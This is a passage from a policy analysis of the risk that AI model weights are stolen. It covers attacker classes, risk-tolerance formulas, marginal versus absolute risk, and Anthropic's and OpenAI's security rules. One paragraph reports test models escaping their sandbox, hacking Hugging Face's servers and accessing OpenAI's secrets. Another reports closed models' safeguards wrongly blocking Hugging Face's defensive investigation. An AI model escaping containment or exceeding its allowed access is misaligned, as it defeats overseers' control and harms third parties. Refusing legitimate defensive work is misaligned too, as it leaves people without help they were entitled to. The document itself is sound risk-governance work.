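The testers are also much weaker than the attacker that contributes most to the estimate. RAND's OC2 attacker is roughly one capable person working for several weeks with up to $10,000, which a modest test can match. OC4 means about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and OC5 means about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and infrastructure that a state has built over decades. Testers also can't lawfully blackmail an employee or tap a country's telephone network. Penetration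 tests are therefore better evidence about criminals than about states, and a developer that uses its test results for the state's row will get a P that is too low.

### The known record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two leaks RAND cites, of a Meta model and a Mistral model, are consistent with this if theft excludes leaks by people who already had the files. Meta, for instance, had given its weights to outside researchers before they appeared online. The known breaches at AI companies involved material other than weights.

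In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the breach from press reports more than a year later.

The best-documented insider case is from Google. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, with copying confidential files about the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres to a personal account. He began in May 2022, and Google did not discover the copying until around the end of 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files described how Google runs its AI systems and did not include any model weights.

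Two further allegations, both involving OpenAI, became public in October 2026. Neither has been proven. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reported that prosecutors had charged an engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. In the same week, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that a former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts.

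These cases suggest that insiders try to take something from large AI companies more often than the one year in ten assumed in the first example. They may try to take weights less often, because weights are much bulkier than documents and fewer people can reach them. For the same reasons, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' work on research ideas is of limited use for estimating the theft of weights. The experts in that work considered personnel threats highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

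### Why a clean record proves little

The absence of confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, because thefts often don't come to light. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies also have reasons to keep security breaches private, as OpenAI did in 2023, and they can't report thefts they haven't noticed.

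Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers have each guarded valuable weights for three years, giving 15 developer-years, and no theft has become public. We can compare a true risk of theft of 22.3% per developer per year with one of 2%.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Chance of a clean record if the risk is 22.3% | Chance of a clean record if the risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3% | 73.9% |
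| 10% | 71.3% | 97.0% |

If every theft became public, a clean record would be strong evidence for the lower risk. Someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of only 3%. If only one theft in ten became public, the same person should still give it 42%, even though the higher risk implies more than three thefts over the period.

The distillation campaigns are some indirect evidence that thefts are rare. The Chinese companies behind them spent months collecting a leading American model's answers through false accounts, which they would have had less reason to do if they had the model's weights. This is stronger evidence about Chinese companies than about the Chinese state, because an intelligence agency might have the weights and not share them.

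The same gap between thefts and disclosures affects forecasts. A copy, apparently from May 2026, of Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* shows a 41% chance that a leading developer will disclose such a theft by the end of 2026. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and a single small bet had just moved the figure by nearly four percentage points. The question covers four companies and requires one of them to announce a theft, so a secret theft wouldn't count. Even a well-informed market's estimate would therefore depend as much on whether the companies would disclose a theft as on how good their security is.

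Brown and colleagues tested a way to detect more thefts. A developer can hide a signature in each copy of the weights, recording where and when the copy was made, and can then recognise a stolen copy that turns up elsewhere. The signature survived further training in their experiment, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. It also can't help if the thief never lets an outsider see the files.

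### Where the estimates break down

The formula assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely, because the same software flaw can let in both a criminal and a state. In the first example, the assumption hardly affects the result. P would be 20% if the weaker attackers succeeded only in years when the state did too, and 22.9% if no two attackers succeeded in the same year.

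Shared causes lead to far larger errors in estimating *s*. Suppose a developer has four layers of defence and a state has a 30% chance of getting through each. If the layers fail independently, the state has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of getting through all four. If there is also a 5% chance that the state obtains one administrator's account that opens every layer, the total rises to 5.8%, about seven times as high. Adding more layers would barely help, because most of the risk comes from the shared account. Anyone who multiplies the layers' probabilities without checking for shared accounts, suppliers or software will get a figure that is much too low.

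The table's rows can also overlap. If a state recruits an employee, the theft could be counted under either the state or insiders. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the people with access to a leading American company's research secrets were passing them to the other side, rising to 1% in 2026, based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. Dean also assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company worked with the weights, so about five would be compromised if the 0.5% rate applied to them. That would raise the state's *s* considerably, even if insiders acting on their own remained rare.

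A state that finds one path closed can put more effort into another, so removing a path may reduce *s* by less than the calculation suggests. The model's value also affects *a*. Suppose the developer achieves the better security in the first example, but its new model is so capable that the state's chance of trying rises from 0.5 to 0.9. P is then 14.1% instead of 8.1%. An estimate made for the previous model would be too low, even if the defences had not changed.

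AI can change both numbers within months. In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills found a flaw in their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers (Conger, *Autonomous Threat*). According to IBTimes' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. This was a failure of containment, but a human thief with similar tools could use the same methods. RAND's classes rank attackers by people, time and money, and AI may let a small group do work that used to require a large one. If AI raised the criminals' *s* in the first example from 0.01 to 0.1, P would rise from 22.3% to 28.7%.

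Defenders have the same technology. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group of organisations so that they could strengthen their defences, and OpenAI said that it used its models to trace the hidden recorder to the engineer. But the tools don't always help both sides equally. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly blocked its work as an attack, so the company turned to models with published weights. A defender also has to repair a flaw after finding it, and on a system that serves customers this can take longer than exploiting it. A developer therefore needs to revise its estimate whenever a much better hacking model appears, including one of its own.

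## Turning a probability of theft into a decision to train or release

To decide whether to go ahead, a developer needs an estimate of the harm a theft would lead to and a limit on the risk it will accept, as well as the probability of theft. A 22.3% chance of theft a year may be acceptable for a model that is only good at writing advertisements, but far too high for one that can guide somebody through making a virus.

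### The rule

Let P be the compromise probability, H the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe, and T the risk tolerance, here the highest yearly chance of a catastrophe from theft that the decision-maker will accept. The catastrophe needs a theft first, so its probability is P × H, and the developer may proceed only if

P × H ≤ T

Dividing both sides by H gives the highest allowable probability of theft:

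P ≤ T / H

Suppose T is 0.1% a year, or an average of one catastrophe every thousand years, and H is 1%. These numbers are invented, as are the two values of P from the previous section, 22.3% with the present defences and 8.1% with better ones. The limit on P is 0.1% / 1%, or 10%, so of these two options, the developer may proceed only with the better defences.

| Chance of catastrophe given theft (H) | Highest allowable P | Developer at 22.3% | Developer at 8.1% |
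|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Must stop | May proceed |
| 2%, because the next model is more capable | 5% | Must stop | Must stop |
| 0.2%, counting only what the theft adds to rivals' models | 50% | May proceed | May proceed |

In the second row, the developer with an 8.1% chance of theft a year has to stop although its security has not worsened. If it already has the new weights, pausing work on them would leave the chance of theft at 0.7% a month, above the 0.43% or so that a limit of 5% a year allows. It could comply by taking the weights offline, if that cut the chance to the 0.2% a month assumed earlier for offline files.

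T is a risk threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. Because P and H are both uncertain, the developer should leave a margin between its estimate and the limit, and the margin should be larger when the harm is harder to reverse.

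The developer also has to define a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. H is much higher under OpenAI's definition than under Anthropic's, so a tolerance chosen for one definition can't be used for the other.

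### What makes a theft dangerous

Estimating H requires working out what a thief would do with the files. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two linked tasks: mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and severe each path is. Developers have mostly done the first. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies looked at whether a model's abilities *could* cause large-scale harm and seemed to pay less attention to how likely that was.

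The model's abilities limit what a thief can do with it, and how much of that the thief achieves depends partly on computing power. A few chips are enough to ask a model for help with a weapon, but running thousands of copies to attack computer networks or do AI research takes a data centre. So a state can use a stolen model in ways that a criminal group can't, though the difference in computing power hardly matters for some of the worst uses.

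An attacker's intentions can matter more than its resources. A state that steals a model probably wants to catch up economically or militarily, and a pandemic would harm its own people too. A disgruntled employee might publish the weights, and then anyone could use them. The table gives each of the three attackers from the previous section its own value of H. These values are invented and average about 1% with the present defences.

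| Thief | Chance of theft now | H | Risk now | Risk with better security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 0.9% | 5% | 0.045% | 0.009% |
| Insiders | 2% | 4% | 0.080% | 0.020% |
| A state | 20% | 0.5% | 0.100% | 0.038% |
| Total | | | 0.225% | 0.067% |

(Adding the rows ignores the small chance that two attackers succeed in the same year.)

The state accounts for 87% of the expected thefts but only 44% of the risk. Improving defences only against the state therefore prevents far more thefts than improving them only against criminals and insiders, but it leaves a higher risk, 0.163% compared with 0.129%. The developer needs both improvements to meet the 0.1% tolerance.

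The state's 0.5% is the weak point in this calculation. A state might pass the weights to an ally, lose them to another thief, or use them in a war. If the state's H were 2%, the risk with better security would be 0.179%, and the developer would have to stop.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A theft adds less danger once anybody can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

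"Not significantly better" is a generous test for the open model. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would have been six months.

Whether the lag is taken to be four or six months can decide whether a developer may proceed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stolen model brings a 0.25% chance of catastrophe for each month that it stays ahead of open models, and adds nothing after that. With a four-month lag, H is 1% and the limit on P is 10%. With a six-month lag, H is 1.5% and the limit is 6.7%, so the developer whose P is 8.1% would have to stop.

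The true lag may be longer still. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers whose versions may perform worse than the original. If the lag were eight months, the limit on P would be 5%.

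A general index may also be a poor guide to the abilities that make a theft dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lag frontier models in hacking by four to seven months, down from a previous estimate of six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of six to seven months, from October 2026. A developer worried about biological weapons would need a comparison on biological tasks, because a model can match another's average score and still lack the relevant skill.

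Epoch compares models that are already public, so its four-month lag runs from release. A thief who steals a model five months before release has those five months as well as the lag, or nine months in total. At 0.25% a month, H is then 2.25% and the limit is 4.4%. On the same assumptions, a theft in the fifth month after release would add nothing. H should therefore be higher for the months before release than for the months after, even if theft is less likely before release.

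The assumption that all months count equally is probably wrong too. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before the same hacking abilities become available without safeguards. If a thief gets the weights at the start of that period, defenders will have barely begun to prepare, so the first month may be the most dangerous.

### Absolute and marginal risk

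When a capable open model appears, a theft adds less danger, so the limit on P rises. The world is no safer, because everyone now has the abilities the developer was guarding. Whether the developer may count the open model in its favour depends on whether it judges absolute risk (the total) or marginal risk (the increase over some baseline).

In the invented example, suppose a thief has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with the stolen model and would have a 0.8% chance using rivals' models instead. If H measures absolute risk, it is 1% and the limit on P is 10%. Marginal risk is the difference between the two chances, so using it lowers H to 0.2% and raises the limit to 50%. The developer's P is 22.3%, so under the marginal standard it may proceed without improving its security.

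The argument for using marginal risk is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If a thief can download a model almost as good, guarding the weights at great expense prevents little harm. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, adds that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. European transport offers a precedent, as a new system there must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

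The decision then depends on the baseline against which a model's added risk is measured. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers compare new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The more recent the baseline, the less risk each new model seems to add. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about a shift towards baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. Ziosi and colleagues describe the result as a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk rises undetected.

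The right baseline for theft is whatever the thief could get otherwise. An open model is a good substitute for stolen weights, but a rival's closed model is a poor one because its owner can log requests and close accounts. The case is harder when the rival's closed model is just as capable and just as badly guarded, because a thief who failed at one company could succeed at the other.

Suppose five such companies each have an independent 22.3% chance of theft. Each can argue that its own weakness matters only if nobody steals from the other four, which has a probability of 0.777⁴, or 36.4%. Its marginal contribution is then 22.3% × 36.4%, or 8.1%, which is below the 10% limit, so all five go ahead. The chance that a thief gets at least one of the models is 1 − 0.777⁵, or 71.7%, and with H at 1% the yearly risk of catastrophe is about seven times the tolerance. The five marginal contributions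 add up to only 41%, so the companies' calculations leave out about 31 percentage points of the risk of theft.

This supports the complaint in the LessWrong discussion *Marginal risk is BS* that the concept of marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". The post questions whether, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk is simply three to ten times smaller than the total. In the example, each of the five companies makes a marginal contribution almost nine times smaller than the total. A commenter replied that developers don't justify their work this way, and instead believe that their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. That may be true of their motives, but GovAI found that some companies' policies let them relax safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

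Counting models that rivals are expected to release makes the problem worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favours marginal analysis but says that it doesn't show how much harm an open model could cause later.

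A fixed baseline avoids the drift by keeping H at 1% however good rivals' models become. OpenAI uses one when it compares the help a model gives novices making biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. But with a fixed baseline, the developer may have to spend heavily to prevent a theft that would change little.

A developer can also report both figures, which seems the most defensible approach. The marginal figure shows what its own restraint would achieve, and the absolute figure shows whether the situation is acceptable. Anthropic's 2026 policy takes this approach and requires reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a marginal argument, the board and an independent trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive.

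### Who sets the tolerance, and at what level

The formula doesn't help choose T. Koessler and colleagues identify three main methods in other industries: copying another industry's limit, weighing costs against benefits, and looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Most regulators seem to have used the first method.

Copying other industries' risk limits would be very demanding for AI developers. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Even the loosest limit is a thousand times stricter than the 0.1% in the example. With H at 1%, that limit would cap the yearly chance of theft at 0.01%, about 1/800 of the better-protected developer's.

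A developer could reply that AI offers more benefits than a chemical tanker and so justifies a higher tolerance. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a looser limit, and think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because no other industry is comparable. But those benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators used company revenues in aviation to calculate how much benefit should outweigh one death, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with so much uncertainty and so many hard-to-quantify harms.

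A company is badly placed to make this choice alone because it profits from going ahead while the public bears most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues would ideally leave the choice to regulators. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines the tolerance as the risk that society is willing to accept and recommends that developers consult the public, and regulators where possible. It suggests starting with a probability limit for a described event, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a model enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure. When it was published, no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of that kind.

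Whoever sets T should do so before seeing the estimate. A company that already knows its risk is 0.225% has an incentive to set T just above that, say at 0.25%, so that it can proceed.

Many industries use two limits instead of one. Above the upper limit, the activity may not go ahead. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. With an upper limit of 0.1%, a lower limit of 0.01% and H at 1%, the developer at 8.1% could proceed but would have to keep improving its security until P fell to 1% or further measures failed that cost test. Under a single limit of 0.1%, it would not have to improve further, because P is already below 10%.

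### What the limit covers

A limit for each model is easy to apply, but the risks add up. Three models that each carry a 0.081% risk would all pass, although their combined risk could be as high as 0.243%. The combined risk would be lower if the models sat on the same servers and one break-in took all three, since much of the danger would then come from the most capable model. A yearly limit for everything the developer holds avoids this problem and also covers old models that nobody uses. US regulators made a similar change for rocket launches, replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three.

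Theft is also only one way a model can cause a catastrophe. If the 0.1% must also cover misuse by customers and escape by the model, and is split equally among the three, the limit on P falls to 3.3%. And if five developers each run the full 0.1% risk, the public faces a total risk of about 0.5%.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a twelve-month limit suits the business calendar but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. In the rule used here, P should therefore count the thefts in one year, and H should cover everything the thieves might do with the model afterwards.

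A developer decides several times whether to continue with the same model. If it checks the risk of each stage separately against the same limit, the total risk can exceed that limit. Suppose the better-protected developer has a 0.7% monthly chance of theft during five months of training and internal use, rising to 1.1% after release. The chance of theft is 3.5% over the first five months and 7.5% over the remaining seven. Both are below a 10% limit, so the developer approves each step, but the chance over the whole year is 10.6%.

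Separate limits prevent this. The developer could allow a 4% chance of theft before release and 6% after it. It could then train the model and use it internally, but not release it without better security. Keeping the model internal for the last seven months would carry a 4.8% chance of theft, which is within the limit. The decision to start a run needs the most caution of the three, because H is still a forecast.

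### When to reopen the decision

A decision to proceed is only as reliable as its estimates, which can change. A better hacking model raises P, a new way of drawing out a model's abilities raises H, and a new open model lowers H if the developer counts only marginal risk.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. For theft, these could include an intrusion into the training systems or the departure of a key administrator with a grudge.

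Holding reviews only on fixed dates would be too slow. If H doubled a month after a review and the next review was five months away, the developer at 8.1% would spend five months above its limit. Stopping should also require weaker evidence than resuming, because a developer cannot take back a stolen model, while it can end an unnecessary pause at any time.

### A probability or a security level

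The analysis so far applies to a rule that caps the probability of theft. The alternative is a rule that requires a specific security level, such as "no training above this capability threshold without SL3".

A probability rule makes its assumptions visible, so anyone who sees the calculation can ask why the state's chance of trying is 0.5 and recalculate with 0.8. But the same openness makes the answer easy to adjust. If the developer whose P is 22.3% lowers the state's chance of trying from 0.5 to 0.2, P falls to 10.7%. If it then lowers H from 1% to 0.9%, the risk is 0.096% and the developer passes. Both changes are within the range of honest disagreement, but neither improves security.

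Koessler and colleagues foresaw this incentive and noted that calculation gives a convenient estimate "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest having different people estimate each step, so that nobody can steer the total. For theft, one group could estimate how often states attack, another how well the defences hold, and a third what a thief would do with the model.

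A level rule is harder to manipulate because it refers to things an inspector can look for, such as copies of the weights on laptops. But you can't tell from the level how much risk the developer is accepting. On Dean's reading of RAND's scale, the same level can mean a 5% or a 26.5% chance of theft a year, depending on how often the attacker tries. With H at 1%, the risk is 0.05% in the first case, which is half the tolerance, and 0.265% in the second, which is more than twice the tolerance.

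For AI risk in general, Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds and the matching safeguards. Because risk estimates are unreliable, they would then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide what to require of power plants. According to Ziosi and colleagues, when developers skip the risk thresholds, their capability thresholds often leave out the attackers and other circumstances that determine the harm, which makes any particular safeguard hard to justify.

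Anthropic's 2026 recommendations to the industry have some of this structure. Under them, developers of models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons should show that neither misuse nor theft makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on who the strongest plausible attackers are. Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly", so an outsider can't calculate whether SL4 is enough.

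With a number for T, the developer could calculate which security level it needs and let inspectors check the measures. It would have to repeat the calculation for each new model. If SL3 gave the developer its 8.1%, SL3 would be enough while H was 1%, but the same measures would fall short once H reached 2%.

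## How developers' safety policies state the condition

A policy that makes training or release depend on security has to specify which abilities trigger the condition, how secure the weights must then be, which steps the developer must delay until they are, who decides, and what happens if the security isn't ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies on these points. They differ most on the last point. Anthropic once promised to delete a model it couldn't protect, while Google DeepMind may decide that its existing security is good enough.

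### Anthropic's version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, which the company has since replaced, had the firmest rules of the three policies on what to do when security falls short.

Anthropic set thresholds in two fields, weapons and AI research. The first weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first AI research threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached either threshold required the ASL-3 Security Standard. The higher thresholds were the ability to substantially help a state's weapons programme and the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expected models that reached these to need at least ASL-4 security,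 a standard it had not yet written. It set no threshold for hacking but promised to keep assessing it.

Anthropic would test a model fully once it had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. If the company couldn't show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would treat the model as having reached it and apply the standard. Testers had to assume that theft was possible, so they used versions of the model without its trained refusals and allowed for a thief who steals the model in the following months and improves it.

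This rule needs a safety buffer, so that tests flag a model before it reaches the threshold. Suppose a model crosses the threshold just after one round of tests, the next round comes six months later, and the decision takes another month, about as long as Anthropic allowed. At the invented rate of 2% a month used earlier, the chance of theft over those seven months is 13.2%. Anthropic originally prescribed a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it switched to informal forecasts of how far a model might improve before the next tests, because it considered the science of testing too immature to set a precise buffer.

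Anthropic defined the ASL-3 Security Standard by the attackers it should stop. The company had to be "highly protected" against activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that attack widely without specific targets. This version newly excluded employees with access to systems that process the weights. States that specifically target Anthropic were also out of scope, as were about ten non-state groups with similar resources. The 2023 policy was stricter, requiring that even states be unable to steal ASL-3 weights without significant expense.

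Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is a reason not to worry about a state using the weights itself, but the state could also pass them on or lose them to another thief.

To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to map the ways each attacker might reach the weights, follow recognised security frameworks, plan independent audits and simulated attacks, and document how it would meet the same criteria on partners' machines. It expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or related work. Otherwise, the policy mostly lists areas to protect, such as access to systems and the supply of hardware and software, and lets the company choose the measures. Anthropic made its requirements less prescriptive in 2024 so that it could adapt them as it learned more.

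The ASL-3 security standard applied to storing a model as well as deploying it, so it covered internal use and archived copies. Once it met the standard, Anthropic could train beyond a threshold even if its safeguards against misuse by customers weren't ready. This makes sense because theft is one of the main ways outsiders could misuse a model that customers can't access yet.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company met the standard. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, but the policy didn't require either body to approve it. The company also had to review and re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

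### Interim measures, deletion and pauses

If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it immediately, the company promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve an interim measure that was quicker or simpler to put in place than the full standard, as long as it gave the same level of assurance. One example was moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else.

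Anthropic's policy was much stricter if no interim measure was good enough, stating, "In the security context, we will delete model weights." Anthropic added that this should rarely be necessary because interim protections were available. The policy set no deadline for moving from one response to the next, so "promptly" could mean a week or several months, during which the weights would remain exposed.

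Anthropic promised that until it met the security standard a model required, it would not train another model with "comparable or greater capabilities." It would compare the two models' effective compute during the new model's pretraining and pause if the new model matched the first. As a hypothetical example, suppose model A used 100 units of effective compute and needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic could start training model B, planned at 400 units, but would have to pause at 100 units until the security was ready.

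The clause therefore restricted continuing a run, not starting one. It also relied on a comparison made during pretraining. If model B stayed below 100 units but overtook model A through reinforcement learning afterwards, only the regular tests would detect this. Because the clause needed an earlier model for comparison, it did not cover the first model to cross a threshold. For that model, Anthropic relied on its tests, the storage rules and the officer's discretion. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could limit its further training until ASL-3 security was in place.

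### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers three areas of ability, with a High and a Critical threshold in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
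| Hacking | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

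The thresholds are meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote a year later to explain how it complies with the law, uses lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, uses test results and other evidence to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework has no general rule that a model counts as over the threshold unless tests show otherwise. But OpenAI reports in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated models that way out of caution.

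OpenAI's framework covers every leading model the company plans to release. It also covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only employees use them. During training, OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. Whether the condition takes effect during training therefore depends on a forecast, and a model that is riskier than forecast could go untested until training ends.

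A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, but "appropriate security controls" while OpenAI is still developing it. The distinction follows the different times at which the two dangers begin. For self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard in the framework's table for the High level. Appendix C.3 describes what OpenAI requires:

- **Threat models.** OpenAI works out how outsiders and employees might reach its models, and keeps this analysis up to date.
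- **Layers of defence.** These include guarded data centres, separate networks, isolated workloads and encryption.
- **Limited access.** Staff get only the access their jobs require, sign in with more than one proof of identity and use managed devices. OpenAI logs and reviews their access.
- **Software and suppliers.** Engineers review code for security flaws, more than one person approves changes to critical infrastructure, and the company vets its suppliers.
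- **Daily operations.** Staff are on call around the clock, repair known flaws and run simulated attacks.
- **Audits.** Outside auditors check the controls, and OpenAI shares the main findings internally and summarises them for the public.

These are all practices, and none specifies an attacker that OpenAI should be able to stop. The appendix mentions "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur to an intelligence agency. Two companies could follow every item on the list and still differ greatly in security, because each item can be done well or badly. RAND lists multi-factor authentication at SL1. The appendix omits the hardware limit on outgoing data that RAND adds at SL4.

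OpenAI's appendix suggests tests for its safeguards against misuse by customers and against models that act harmfully on their own. One example is measuring how much effort expert testers need to get around them. It suggests none for the security controls, apart from the general requirement for audits and simulated attacks. It is also unclear how firmly the list of security controls binds the company. OpenAI says it "will require" these practices for High models, but the introduction to the appendix describes its contents as illustrative examples that OpenAI may not apply to every launch.

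AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, made a similar criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It thought the security controls were fine in their general direction, but that principles like these make it impossible to evaluate a company's level of security. It also said the controls lacked very ambitious measures and, more importantly, accountability. That last complaint is a little too strong, since the framework's appendix calls for outside audits and public summaries. But the framework doesn't set a level of protection to audit against, so an auditor can only confirm that a practice exists and works as described.

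### What "halt further development" means

For a Critical model in any of the three areas, OpenAI's table requires the company to "halt further development" until it has *specified* safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this instruction would let OpenAI resume development once it had written the standard down, even if it hadn't yet met it.

OpenAI also requires Critical systems to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release them, which closes much of that gap. The two passages together are most sensibly read as requiring OpenAI to stop development, write the standard, meet it, and only then resume. The company also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, so the halt may have been a placeholder for rules it intended to write by then.

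The framework doesn't define "further development". The term clearly covers continuing the training run, but it is less clear whether it covers running safety tests, teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, or letting engineers use the model for their daily work. When OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it paused only the work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

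The first edition, from December 2023, set simpler thresholds. OpenAI gave each model a risk score and allowed release only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and further development only if it was "high" or lower. For security, it used the score *before* safeguards and promised protection against theft for any model that scored "high" or "critical". This was the right score to use because a thief can remove a model's refusals.

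OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints for one-year terms, only makes recommendations. Leadership can decide without it, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

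OpenAI doesn't specify what happens if a High model lacks the required security during training. The advisory group can ask for more evidence, or recommend other safeguards or a different kind of release. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's promise to delete weights, and it requires a pause only at the Critical level. A High model with weak security would violate the framework, but OpenAI's leaders would decide how to respond.

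### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

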